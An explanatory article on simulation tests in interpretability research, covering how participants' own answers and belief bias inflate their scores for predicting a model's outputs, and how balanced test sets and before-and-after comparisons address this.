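# Measuring whether people predict a model's outputs or give their own answers

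## What a simulation test measures, and how a participant's own opinion enters

In a simulation test, people try to predict what an AI model will output for a given input, whether or not that output is right. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make AI models understandable to people, use these tests to find out how well someone understands a model, and usually whether an explanation has helped. An explanation here is any material meant to help people understand the model, such as highlighted words in a text, example cases, or the model's stated reasons. The property being tested is usually called simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

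A weakness of the test is that a participant can ignore the model, answer the question themselves, and still score well. This can happen because many of the models in these experiments do tasks that people can also do, such as telling a favourable film review from an unfavourable one, and get most items right.

### One film review and four quantities

Take an invented example. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) labels film reviews as positive or negative. One review reads: "The plot makes no sense, the jokes fall flat, and I left before the end." The classifier outputs "positive". A participant reads the review, without seeing that output, and has to say what the classifier will output. Four quantities are in play:

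- the model output, which is the answer the model actually gives (positive);
- the true label, which is the answer the dataset records as correct (negative);
- the participant's own answer, which is what they personally believe the correct answer to be (almost certainly negative);
- the participant's prediction, which is what they say the model will output.

The researcher marks the prediction against the model output. Here "positive" earns the point, even though the review is negative. Simulation accuracy is the share of the n items on which the prediction pᵢ equals the model output mᵢ. The true label does not affect it. *InterroLang* (2023), a paper on explaining language models through dialogue, states in its definition that the output to guess "can also be a wrong classification".

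A participant's own answer usually matches the true label, but the two can differ. The participant may miss the sarcasm in a review, or the dataset may contain a mistake. Where researchers did not record participants' own answers, they have to use the true label instead, which is reasonable only on tasks that people find easy.

A conflict item is one on which the participant's own answer differs from the model's output, as with the invented review. If the participant and the classifier both label a review negative, the prediction "negative" could come from knowledge of the classifier or from reading the review, and the response doesn't show which. On a conflict item, these two sources lead to different responses.

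Belief projection means expecting the model to give the same answer as oneself. Belief bias, an older term from psychology, means letting the believability of a conclusion affect a judgement that should rest on something else, such as logical validity. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) brought this older term into the discussion of simulation tests. A participant who has misunderstood the task and is just labelling reviews shows neither, strictly speaking, but gives the same responses as one who projects.

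### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The test in its present form goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, though later papers also credit a 2016 paper by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo with the idea of simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim saw little agreement on what interpretability was or how to measure it. The most direct way to measure it is to have experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, but this is slow and expensive. They therefore also proposed simpler experiments with lay people. The results would depend on the quality of the explanation and not on whether the model was right, and two of the experiments were simulation tests.

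In forward simulation, participants predict the model output on a new input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had them do so with an explanation in front of them, "regardless of the true output". Hase and Bansal found a flaw in that arrangement, because many explanations give the output away. One common method, LIME, lists influential words with weights, and its display includes a predicted probability from which anyone can read off the answer. Their own forward test therefore ran in four steps:

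1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and model outputs.
2. They predicted the output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new inputs again, still without seeing explanations for them.

The change in accuracy between the second step and the fourth is the estimate of what the explanations contributed.

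The meaning of "counterfactual simulation" has changed since 2017. Doshi-Velez and Kim showed participants an input, the model's output and an explanation, and asked them what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Because creative answers are hard to collect in quantity, Hase and Bansal had the researcher edit the input instead. In their version, which is how the term is now used, the participant sees the model's output on the original input and predicts its output on the edited one.

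One of their items started from the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had classified as positive. The edited version began "Mostly just bothers". A participant relying on their own reading might well expect "negative", but the output stayed positive. Three of six responses were right before participants saw explanations, and five of six were right afterwards. Six responses are too few to prove anything about the explanations, but the item shows that participants may have to predict an output they disagree with.

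*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives a formal version of the test for models that answer questions. In this version, x is the original input, y is the model's answer to it, x′ is the same background text with a different question, and e is an explanation of y. The participant predicts the model's answer to x′, first from x, y and x′, and then again with e added. The test measures how much closer the second prediction is to the model's actual answer.

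*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter variant. Participants judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically entails an answer to the altered question. If it doesn't, the item is counted as unsimulatable and excluded from the accuracy figure. Hase and Bansal instead required a prediction on every item, so that a method could not score well by covering only a few cases. That requirement can bring in participants' own opinions, because someone who must answer with nothing to go on will probably give the answer they think is right.

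### Why researchers treat prediction as evidence of understanding

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) start from a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of the input. People consider such a model interpretable because they can picture how it works and predict its output. Colin and colleagues generalise from this example that someone understands the rules a model uses if they can apply those rules and predict its output correctly.

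In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) describe simulatability as one of the only evaluations with human participants that test whether explanations make a model interpretable, rather than whether people like them. They also call it the most widely used of these evaluations, because it suits so many kinds of task.

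A participant's score can understate or overstate how well they understand the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a participant may have learned several real associations between words and outputs without knowing how the model combines them, and so may still predict badly. Overstatement is the more awkward problem, because a high score is evidence of understanding only if people who do not understand the model would score lower. On easy tasks with accurate models, they may not score much lower.

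### How much a participant can score without thinking about the model

Suppose a model is right on 85 out of 100 items. One participant knows the true label of every item and answers with it, without considering the model. Her answers match the model's output on the 85 items it gets right, so her simulation accuracy is 85%. A second participant also predicts the model's output correctly on those 85 items, and he has learned to predict half of its 15 errors, so his accuracy is 92.5%. His score is only 7.5 points higher than hers, even though he knows a good deal about how the model fails and she knows nothing about it.

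In general, if the model is right on a share a of the items, and a participant who otherwise answers with the true label can predict a share k of its errors, the score is a + k(1 − a). Going from no knowledge of the errors to complete knowledge moves the score by 1 − a, so the more accurate the model, the less room there is. With a model that is right 95% of the time, knowing half its errors is worth 2.5 points. (In a two-way choice, knowing that the model will err is enough to know its output. With more categories the participant must also know which wrong answer it will give.)

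Differences in ordinary reading skill can produce score gaps just as large. Suppose a third participant also ignores the model but misjudges one review in ten, at the same rate whether the model is right or wrong. She matches the model on 76.5 of the 85 items it gets right and, by accident, on 1.5 of the 15 it gets wrong, for a total of 78%. She scores 7 points lower than the first participant, although neither of them knows anything about the model.

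These figures are realistic. Hase and Bansal's film-review model was right on 80.93% of its test data and their income model on 83.49%, so a participant who gave the true label for every item would have scored about 81% and 83% on randomly chosen test items. Hase and Bansal avoided this by choosing test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. On the longer of their two tests, which had 32 items, a gap of 7.5 points is between two and three answers.

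Comparing people who saw explanations with people who did not removes only the part of the score that participants' own opinions contribute equally in both groups. But an explanation may also make the item itself easier to judge. If highlighting "fall flat" and "no sense" stops the careless reader from misreading reviews, her score rises from 78% to 85%, and the researcher may conclude that the explanation taught her about the model, even though she has still not considered it.

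González and colleagues observed participants giving the correct answer instead of the model's. They had trained one model to follow a crude rule, which was to pick the first place in a passage where the last word of the question occurs. Participants selected the words they thought the model would choose, and saw its answer after each item. Among those given no explanations, 48% of selections matched the correct answer and only 16% matched the model's output. The researchers did not record participants' own answers, so the correct answer stands in for them here. Still, participants who had learned the rule would have shown nearly the reverse pattern, since the model was right on only about 15% of the questions. If the model had usually been right, participants who gave the correct answer would have appeared to predict it well.

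### Two tasks that resemble a simulation test

The first is making a decision with a model's advice. Suppose an editor has to file the invented film review under "positive" or "negative", and the classifier suggests "positive". The right decision is "negative", and the editor should use their own opinion to reach it. In a simulation test, "negative" would be the wrong answer. A participant who mistakes a simulation test for the advice task will reasonably and deliberately give their own answer.

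Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran both tasks on the same 24 pictures of food. In one experiment, participants saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge it to be above a given percentage. In the other, they made that judgement themselves, with the AI's recommendation in view. Participants trusted and preferred explanations built from example pictures when predicting the AI, but favoured explanations that listed ingredients when deciding for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to attend to the AI, which they may not do when making their own decision. By the arithmetic above, a participant in the prediction experiment who simply answered from the displayed fat content would have scored 75%, because the AI was right on 75% of the plates.

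The second is rating how convincing an explanation is. Hase and Bansal had participants score explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system gave its output, then compared the ratings with the same people's predictions. On the film reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest link is possible, but this result doesn't justify using ratings in place of a test. In Buçinca and colleagues' advice experiment, too, participants preferred the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's errors with the example pictures.

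### What a study designer has to settle

A designer who wants the score to reflect knowledge of the model has to work through the following questions, roughly in this order:

1. Why do participants answer with their own opinion? Someone who has misread the task needs a different remedy from someone who sincerely expects the model to agree with them.
2. Which items should the test contain, and on how many of them should the participant and the model disagree?
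3. How should the instructions put the task, and how can the researcher check that participants have understood it?
4. Do instruction, feedback and payment for correct predictions change what participants do, or only what they say they are doing?
5. Which ways of scoring the responses can tell imitation of the model from opinion?
6. Can a language model, known in this role as a simulator, take the participant's place? Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that simulators, too, can score well by solving the task directly.

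## Why people answer with their own opinion

The classifier in the earlier example labelled a hostile film review "positive". A participant who predicts "negative" loses the point, and she could have arrived at that prediction in at least four ways:

- She has misread the task. She thinks the researcher is asking whether the review is positive or negative.
- She is saving effort. She knows the question is about the classifier, but working out what it might do takes time, and her own reading of the review comes to her at once.
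- She is projecting her beliefs. She takes it for granted that the classifier will label the review as she would.
- She is making the best guess available. All she knows about the classifier is that it is usually right, so she picks the label that is probably right.

The researcher records the same word in all four cases. Clearer instructions may help someone who has misread the task, but they do not help someone who is guessing sensibly, because she is already following them.

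### When a participant's own answer is the best prediction

Suppose she knows that the classifier is right on 85% of reviews, and she is 95% sure that this one is negative. The classifier will output "negative" if the review is negative and the classifier is right (0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075), or if the review is positive and the classifier is wrong (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075). The total probability is 81.5%, so she should predict "negative", even though that prediction is wrong for this review.

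Let a be the model's accuracy and q the probability that a participant's own answer is correct. If the model's errors are independent of the participant's, the participant's own answer matches the model's output in a two-way choice with probability aq + (1 − a)(1 − q), which is above one half whenever a and q are both above one half.

Knowing that the model gets 15% of reviews wrong doesn't help her unless she also has some idea which ones. If she tried to allow for the errors by going against her own reading on a random 15% of reviews, her expected accuracy would fall from 81.5% to about 72%.

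With more categories, the argument can hold even for a poor model. A model that chooses among ten categories might be right only 40% of the time. If it spreads its errors evenly over the other nine, each wrong category has a probability of less than 7%, so the correct one is still by far the best guess of its answer.

A participant who gives her own answer on every item may therefore have understood the instruction and followed it. Her responses show only that she doesn't know where this model fails, or isn't using that knowledge. This argument depends on what she believes about the model's accuracy. If she learns that a two-way classifier is usually wrong on reviews of a certain kind, her own answer becomes the worse prediction for those reviews, and giving it can no longer be justified as a best guess.

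### Belief bias in syllogisms

For decades before anyone ran a simulation test, psychologists studied how people's opinions affect their judgement. They usually gave participants syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked them to judge whether each one was valid, regardless of whether they believed the conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are.

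Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, built some of their problems from the premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive". These premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Everyone knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this does not follow from the premises, which could both be true even if cigarettes were the only addictive things.

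Most participants read the premises in a short passage written like a current affairs article and said whether the conclusion followed. The table shows the percentage who accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
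| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, participants accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. Logic still affected their answers, most clearly for unbelievable conclusions, where they accepted far more valid ones than invalid ones.

Evans and colleagues also checked whether some participants consistently relied on logic and others on belief. In the third experiment, everyone judged two valid conclusions that were hard to believe. About half accepted one conclusion, whether or not they had accepted the other. The researchers concluded that logic and belief compete within each person. If the same holds in simulation tests, a participant may try to predict the model's output on one item and give her own opinion on the next.

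A common explanation of belief bias is that answering from belief is quick and easy, while logical analysis is slow and takes effort. As this explanation implies, time pressure makes the bias worse. People who had to respond within ten seconds showed more belief bias and made fewer logically correct decisions. González and colleagues apply this finding to simulation tests, many of which rely on crowd workers, who earn more per hour if they hurry. They add that people rely more on belief when the material is neutral, such as passages from Wikipedia, than when it is threatening or offensive.

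Some researchers dispute the effort explanation. *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* reports five experiments in which people judged conclusions by either validity or believability. The results conflict with the view that people respond from belief by default. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019) question the evidence from response times. People who reason well about syllogisms tend to take longer, but that doesn't show that they have more logical ability, because they may have understood that the task calls for analysis.

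A syllogism contains everything needed to judge it, and the truth of its conclusion is no evidence that the argument is valid. In a simulation test, however, a participant's opinion about the right answer is evidence about the model's output, provided the model is usually right. It makes sense to call answering with that opinion a bias only if the participant had better evidence about the model and neglected it.

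### Whether telling people to set belief aside helps

Evans and colleagues considered whether participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions for their third experiment. They told participants to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically from it. They repeated this rule at the end.

When logic and belief conflicted, participants were right 43% of the time, compared with 27% in the first experiment and 48% in the second, both of which used the milder wording. The experiments used different groups of students and partly different problems, so the differences may not be due to the wording. Still, a great deal of belief bias remained despite the emphatic instruction. Given this result, Evans and colleagues thought it implausible that participants were unsure what the task was. They thought that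 if people were failing to accept the logical task, it was because they couldn't do it.

Evans returned to the question with Newstead, Allen and Pollard in *Debiasing by instruction* (1994). A 1992 experiment had suggested that extra instructions about logical necessity could overcome belief bias. In the first of three new experiments, the bias persisted despite such instructions. The second repeated the 1992 procedure exactly and also found significant effects of belief. In the third, elaborated instructions that did not specifically mention logical necessity significantly reduced the bias. From all the experiments, the researchers concluded that elaborated instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

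Instructions may also help only some participants. Thompson (2018) cites evidence that instructions to reason logically improve accuracy only among people with high cognitive capacity. A researcher who relies on instructions in a simulation test could then be measuring differences in general ability.

The response format can also affect how much people rely on their own beliefs. In *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes*, participants received training in the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples give more reliable averages, and then assessed everyday arguments. Belief bias disappeared when they justified their assessments in writing but remained when they used rating scales. In most simulation tests, people make a quick choice between labels, which is closer to a rating than to a written justification.

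Macchi and colleagues interpret these mixed results differently. They think researchers have concentrated on making people think harder and neglected whether people understand what the experimenter wants. They argue that the long instructions in the first experiment of 1983 contained conflicting information. They point out that in ordinary conversation, someone who hears that all flowers fade and all roses fade, and agrees that roses are flowers, is confirming something both speakers know. When Macchi and colleagues subtly changed the instructions, accuracy improved strongly among people with and without training in logic.

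This result makes it harder to rule out misreading as a cause. The 1983 experiment shows that the bias can persist despite stronger wording, but stronger wording is not always clearer. The evidence is also indirect for simulation tests, because people told to judge validity have a procedure they can at least attempt, while people told to predict a model have none if they know nothing about how it works.

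### Own beliefs as the prior, and the explanation as the update

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) treat belief projection as the normal way people think about an AI model. They propose that people start by expecting the AI to decide as they would, and revise this expectation when they see an explanation. They draw on earlier research suggesting that people who know nothing about someone's preferences start by assuming those preferences are like their own, and that people treat computers as social agents.

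They state the theory for an AI that classifies images and for one type of explanation, the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Let x be the image, c a possible label and e the map. The theory uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) × P(c | x)

The last term, the prior, is the probability that a person, before seeing any explanation, gives to the AI choosing label c. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that the person would have offered this map as the reason for label c. The person's prediction after seeing the map is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the labels add up to one.

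To get the likelihood, Yang and colleagues compare the AI's map with the regions that people mark when asked to justify the label. The likelihood falls exponentially as the two maps diverge, at a rate set by λ, the only quantity the researchers have to fit to the data.

In an invented example, a picture could be of a toaster or a quill. Without an explanation, people give a 70% chance that the AI will output "toaster" and a 30% chance of "quill". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the regions people mark for a toaster and 0.8 to those they mark for a quill. With λ = 4, the map is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster". This raises the odds on "quill" from 3:7 to about 3.2:1, so people should now give it a probability of 76%.

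To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 images, of which the AI had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants chose which of two labels the AI had given. One was always the true label. The other was the AI's label if it had made a mistake, or a label it easily confused with the true one if it hadn't. A control group of 41 people saw only the images, and the researchers used their average response to each image as the prior. Another 46 people also saw the saliency maps. Separate groups marked the regions that the researchers used to calculate the likelihood.

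The control group chose the true label on 73% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference between the labels. Always choosing the true label would have matched the AI's answer on only 34% of the images. Seeing the maps made participants 14 percentage points more accurate at predicting the AI's answers on images it got wrong, but slightly less accurate on images it got right. On 33 of the 89 images, participants who saw the map predicted less accurately than those who did not.

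Yang and colleagues then compared the full theory with a version that used the prior alone. In that version explanations have no effect, so it predicts that everyone will respond as the control group did. They fitted λ on 88 images, predicted responses to the remaining one, and repeated this for every image. The full theory's mean squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The average change in accuracy between the groups was 8 points, with a standard deviation of 17, which implies a mean squared error of about 0.035 for the prior alone. Adding the likelihood therefore removed roughly 40% of the error. The full theory's predicted accuracies also had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones across images, though the prior must account for part of that agreement.

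This is good evidence that people revise a starting expectation in the way that Yang and colleagues describe. The evidence for where that expectation comes from is weaker. The researchers measured it by asking for predictions about the AI and did not record participants' own answers, so the true label stands in for them. The 73% figure could arise because people projected their beliefs, because they reasoned that image classifiers are usually right, or because some of them were simply labelling the pictures. The theory's account of updating would work equally well with a starting expectation from any of these sources.

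### Predicting a chatbot's choices

When a question has no right answer, a participant can't reason that the model is probably correct. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) used such questions and recorded each person's own answer. The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States in January 2025 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

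In the first part, participants made nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to another participant or how many to stake on a bet. The choices involved real money, with 1,000 tokens worth a dollar. In the second part, participants predicted what an AI chatbot (OpenAI's language model GPT-4o) had chosen, on average, when acting for a human user in the same problems. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average earned 100 tokens, or ten cents, and nobody learned the results until the end.

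He and colleagues looked for two kinds of projection. One is an error in the group's average prediction, which occurs when people expect the AI to choose as people in general do. When dividing 100 tokens, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. On a scale where 0 means the average prediction matches the average human choice and 1 means it matches GPT-4o's choice, scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

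The other kind, which they call self-projection, concerns differences between individuals. GPT-4o's average choice was the same whoever was predicting it, so participants with accurate beliefs would all have predicted the same number. Instead, for each additional 10 tokens a participant gave away, their prediction of what GPT-4o would give was about 3.5 tokens higher on average, a slope of about 0.35. Across the nine problems, the slope ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 and was always statistically significant. When He and colleagues corrected for careless or noisy choices in six of the problems, the slopes rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

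To check whether participants were repeating numbers they remembered from the first part, the researchers included one problem in the second part that participants had not yet seen, dividing 200 tokens. People who had been generous in the earlier giving problems predicted that GPT-4o would be generous here too. Their bets were much less closely related to this prediction, so participants seem to have projected their generosity in particular.

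Saving effort explains little of the projection. Participants who took longer than the median time on a problem had a slope only about 0.06 lower, compared with a typical slope of 0.4. Frequent users of generative AI did not project significantly less than others, and their predictions were no more accurate.

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the study with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other people. The slopes ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. On average across the problems, self-projection onto GPT-4o was 0.87 times as large as projection onto people. This similarity fits the proposal by Yang and colleagues that people think about an AI much as they think about another person. However, the average predictions about people were much more accurate than those about GPT-4o. The two groups of participants also differed in age and other characteristics, so small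 differences between the studies mean little.

He and colleagues regard self-projection as a misperception, and their mathematical model shows that it can lead people to delegate too many decisions to an AI. But, as in the best-guess argument, someone who expects a chatbot to choose roughly as people do, and is unsure how people choose, can reasonably use her own choice as a clue. He and colleagues also suggest that participants may fall back on a simple default because the prediction is hard. The slope shows that people's own answers affect their predictions, even when they are paid for accuracy, but it doesn't show that each participant was unreasonable.

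### Contamination or starting point

González and colleagues argue that participants' own answers can distort comparisons between explanations. In their reading-comprehension experiment, the ranking of two explanation methods reversed when they switched to a model that behaved unlike a human reader. They doubt that training participants solves the problem, because people will still do what is easier and give their own answer, especially when the model is accurate. They also criticise Hase and Bansal for withholding explanations on test items, which they argue makes the model so hard to learn that participants fall back on their beliefs. On this view, the designer should make participants' opinions useless for the task, for instance by inventing a domain in which nobody has any. In one experiment they cite, participants predicted recommendations of recipes and medicines for aliens.

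Yang and colleagues treat the participant's own answer as the starting point for any explanation. People who use an AI outside the laboratory will bring expectations to it, and a successful explanation corrects the ones that are wrong. A test about aliens removes the misconceptions that the explanation was supposed to correct. Researchers should instead measure what people predict without the explanation, then how far and in which direction the explanation changes their predictions.

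Which position is right depends on what the researcher wants to learn. If the score is meant to show how well someone understands a model, credit for sharing the model's opinions inflates it, and González and colleagues are right to want that credit removed. If researchers want to measure the effect of an explanation, they can leave the starting expectation in, as long as they measure it on the same items and remember that an explanation can also make an item easier to judge.

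Measuring the starting point is of little use, though, on items where people already predict the output correctly, because an explanation can add little. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the gains came from images the AI had got wrong, where its output differed from what most people would say. On either position, the designer therefore has a reason to include items on which participants and the model disagree.

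## Choosing items on which the model and the participant disagree

If a researcher picks test items at random, an accurate model will be wrong on very few of them. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a forward test that used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. The experimenters made sure that the models were 80% to 90% accurate on these texts, so each set of 20 contained only two to four errors. Anyone who gave the true label every time would have scored 80% to 90%.

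Hase and Bansal instead used a balanced test set, with the model right on half the items and wrong on the other half.

### How Hase and Bansal ran their tests

The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates, tested them in person and paid them $15 an hour. They required students to have taken a course in computer science or statistics because some explanations involved conditional probabilities. They excluded two students who did badly on a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten students took a second test with different materials, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

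Each test used either the film reviews or a set of personal records, for which the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each also used one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists five features of the input, such as words, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model very probably gives the same output.
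- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends with a different output.
- Prototype shows the most similar example that the classifier has learned. (This classifier is a separate model, built to work by comparing inputs with examples.)
- Composite combines the other four.

The forward test followed the four steps in the first section, and participants could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, participants saw each original input's true label and the model's output on it. They then predicted the model's output on an edited version of the input twice, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one in view.

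The researchers made the edited versions by generating 10,000 random variations of each input and picking one that gave the output they needed. Most text edits replaced no more than five words with similar ones, and edits to the income records changed one to three entries.

For the forward test, Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. For the counterfactual test, they chose edits so that the output had a 50% chance of staying the same. The screening test checked that participants understood this balance.

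Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.67% of outputs on the film reviews and 70.74% on the income records, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. The table shows how much their accuracy changed afterwards, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The two right-hand columns regroup the responses from the two columns before them by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
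|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

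Only LIME on the income records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) show gains that are statistically significant at the 5% level. The true effect could plausibly be from 2 to 20 points for LIME and from 1 to 18 for Prototype. With twenty comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The ten combinations of dataset and explanation had fewer than four tests each on average, and Hase and Bansal advise caution.

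### What balancing does to the score

Suppose each item has two possible answers, and a participant ignores the model and gives her own answer to every item. Let a be the model's accuracy on the test set, h₁ her accuracy on the items the model gets right, and h₀ her accuracy on the items it gets wrong.

Her answer matches the output when she and the model are both right or both wrong. The previous section's formula assumed that h₁ and h₀ were equal. Without that assumption, her simulation accuracy is

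a·h₁ + (1 − a)(1 − h₀)

With a = 0.5, this simplifies to 0.5 + (h₁ − h₀)/2. If she is equally accurate on both kinds of item, she scores 50%, however well she reads. The table compares a balanced test set with one on which the model is right 85% of the time, as in the first section's examples.

| What the participant does | Score when the model is 85% accurate | Score on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
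| Gives the true label every time | 85% | 50% |
| Gives her own answer (h₁ = 0.9, h₀ = 0.9) | 78% | 50% |
| Gives her own answer (h₁ = 0.9, h₀ = 0.6) | 82.5% | 65% |
| Predicts half the model's errors and otherwise gives the true label | 92.5% | 75% |

Knowing half the model's errors now raises a participant's score by 25 percentage points instead of 7.5. On a 32-item test, that is a difference of eight answers, which a researcher is much more likely to detect than a difference of two or three.

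With more than two categories, someone who always gives the true label still scores 50% on a balanced test set, but someone guessing at random scores less (10% with ten categories). A researcher who compares participants with random guessing could then mistake knowledge of the subject for knowledge of the model.

Hase and Bansal had good reason to balance all four kinds of item, not just right and wrong outputs. Suppose a 32-item test contains 16 errors, all negative reviews that the model labelled positive, and 16 correct outputs, half positive and half negative. The model's output is then "positive" on 24 of the 32 items, so a participant who always predicts "positive" scores 75%. With eight items of each kind, the same participant scores 50%. The disadvantage of balancing is that the model may really tend to output "positive", and participants who have noticed this get no credit for it.

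The counterfactual test needs a different argument, because nobody has recorded a true label for the edited text. If an edit leaves the participant's opinion of the review unchanged, her own answer matches the model's output half the time, since the output changes on half the items. Her answers can match more often if the edits that change the output also change her opinion. In one item, an edit turned "rich with human events" into "vibrant with devoid events", and the output changed from positive to negative. A reader's opinion might change in the same way on seeing "devoid", although only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right even after participants had seen explanations.

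### Errors that people and models share

The 65% in the table comes from someone who knows nothing about the model. The reviews she finds difficult tend to be the ones the model gets wrong. This is likely in practice, because a sarcastic or ambiguous review can mislead both a person and a classifier.

Mistakes in the dataset's labels have the same effect. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 reviews are mislabelled, and that the model's output differs from the label on those 30 and on 120 others. On the 30 mislabelled reviews the model's output is right, and a careful reader will agree with it. These reviews make up 3% of the dataset but 20% of the apparent errors, so they will make up about 10% of a test set in which half the items are apparent errors. A researcher who selects errors should therefore read those reviews before using them.

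Poché and colleagues used language models as simulators and found evidence that they share errors with the model they simulate. In one condition, the simulator received only a description of the task and the category names, with no information about how the model behaved. It still scored above 70% on several datasets balanced so that half the model's outputs were correct. Even if the simulator matched all the correct outputs, it must also have matched at least 40% of the wrong ones to reach 70% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

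By the same arithmetic, the students in the forward test, who averaged 69.71% before seeing any explanations, must have predicted at least about 39% of the model's errors. Unlike the simulators, they had already studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and may have learned from them. They may also have made the same errors themselves. Hase and Bansal did not report participants' own answers to each item, so there is no way to tell how much each factor contributed.

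To estimate how people would score if they relied on their own opinions, a researcher could ask a separate group to label the test items without telling them about the model, then compare their labels with the model's outputs.

These labels could also help researchers choose items. The participant who scores 65% on a balanced test set by giving her own answers disagrees with the model on only 35% of the items, even though the model is wrong on half of them. If researchers instead choose items so that the model's output differs from most people's answer on half of them, people who give their own answers will score close to 50%, whether or not they share the model's errors. Their scores won't be exactly 50% because individuals differ from the majority.

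### What the before-and-after comparison removes

Shared errors inflate the scores of 62.67% and 70.74%, but they have much less effect on the changes in the results table. If a participant scores 65% by giving her own answers, and still gives her own answers after seeing explanations, she will score about 65% again. Her change will be about zero, which is correct because she has learned nothing she can use.

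Balancing also helps with a problem from the first section, where highlighted words helped a careless reader judge reviews correctly and raised her score from 78% to 85%. On a balanced test set, she scores 50% with or without the highlighted words, because with them she gains as many matches on the items the model gets right as she loses on the items it gets wrong.

The two gains don't always cancel out. If explanations raise her accuracy from 0.9 to 1 on the items that the model gets right, and leave it at 0.6 on the others, her score rises from 65% to 70%. This is less likely in Hase and Bansal's forward test, where participants never saw an explanation of a test item. In their counterfactual test, participants could see the explanation of the original input while they judged the edited one, so the explanation could have affected how they read the edited input.

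Practice is another possible cause of improvement. By the second round, participants had studied the 16 examples twice and were seeing the test items again. Every participant received explanations, so no group restudied the examples without them. However, the average change across the five methods in the forward test was close to zero, so practice probably helped little, unless the explanations lowered performance enough to offset it.

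Hase and Bansal also considered regression to the mean, the tendency of people who score badly by chance to do better next time. The largest gains came from groups whose first scores were above average or at most 1.15 points below it, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain those gains.

### What a balanced test set costs

A balanced score describes how well people predict a model that is wrong half the time, and few people would use such a model. To estimate how they would do in ordinary use, the researcher can reweight the results. Let s₁ be the participants' simulation accuracy on items that the model gets right, s₀ their simulation accuracy on items it gets wrong, and A the model's accuracy in ordinary use. The reweighted score is

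A·s₁ + (1 − A)·s₀

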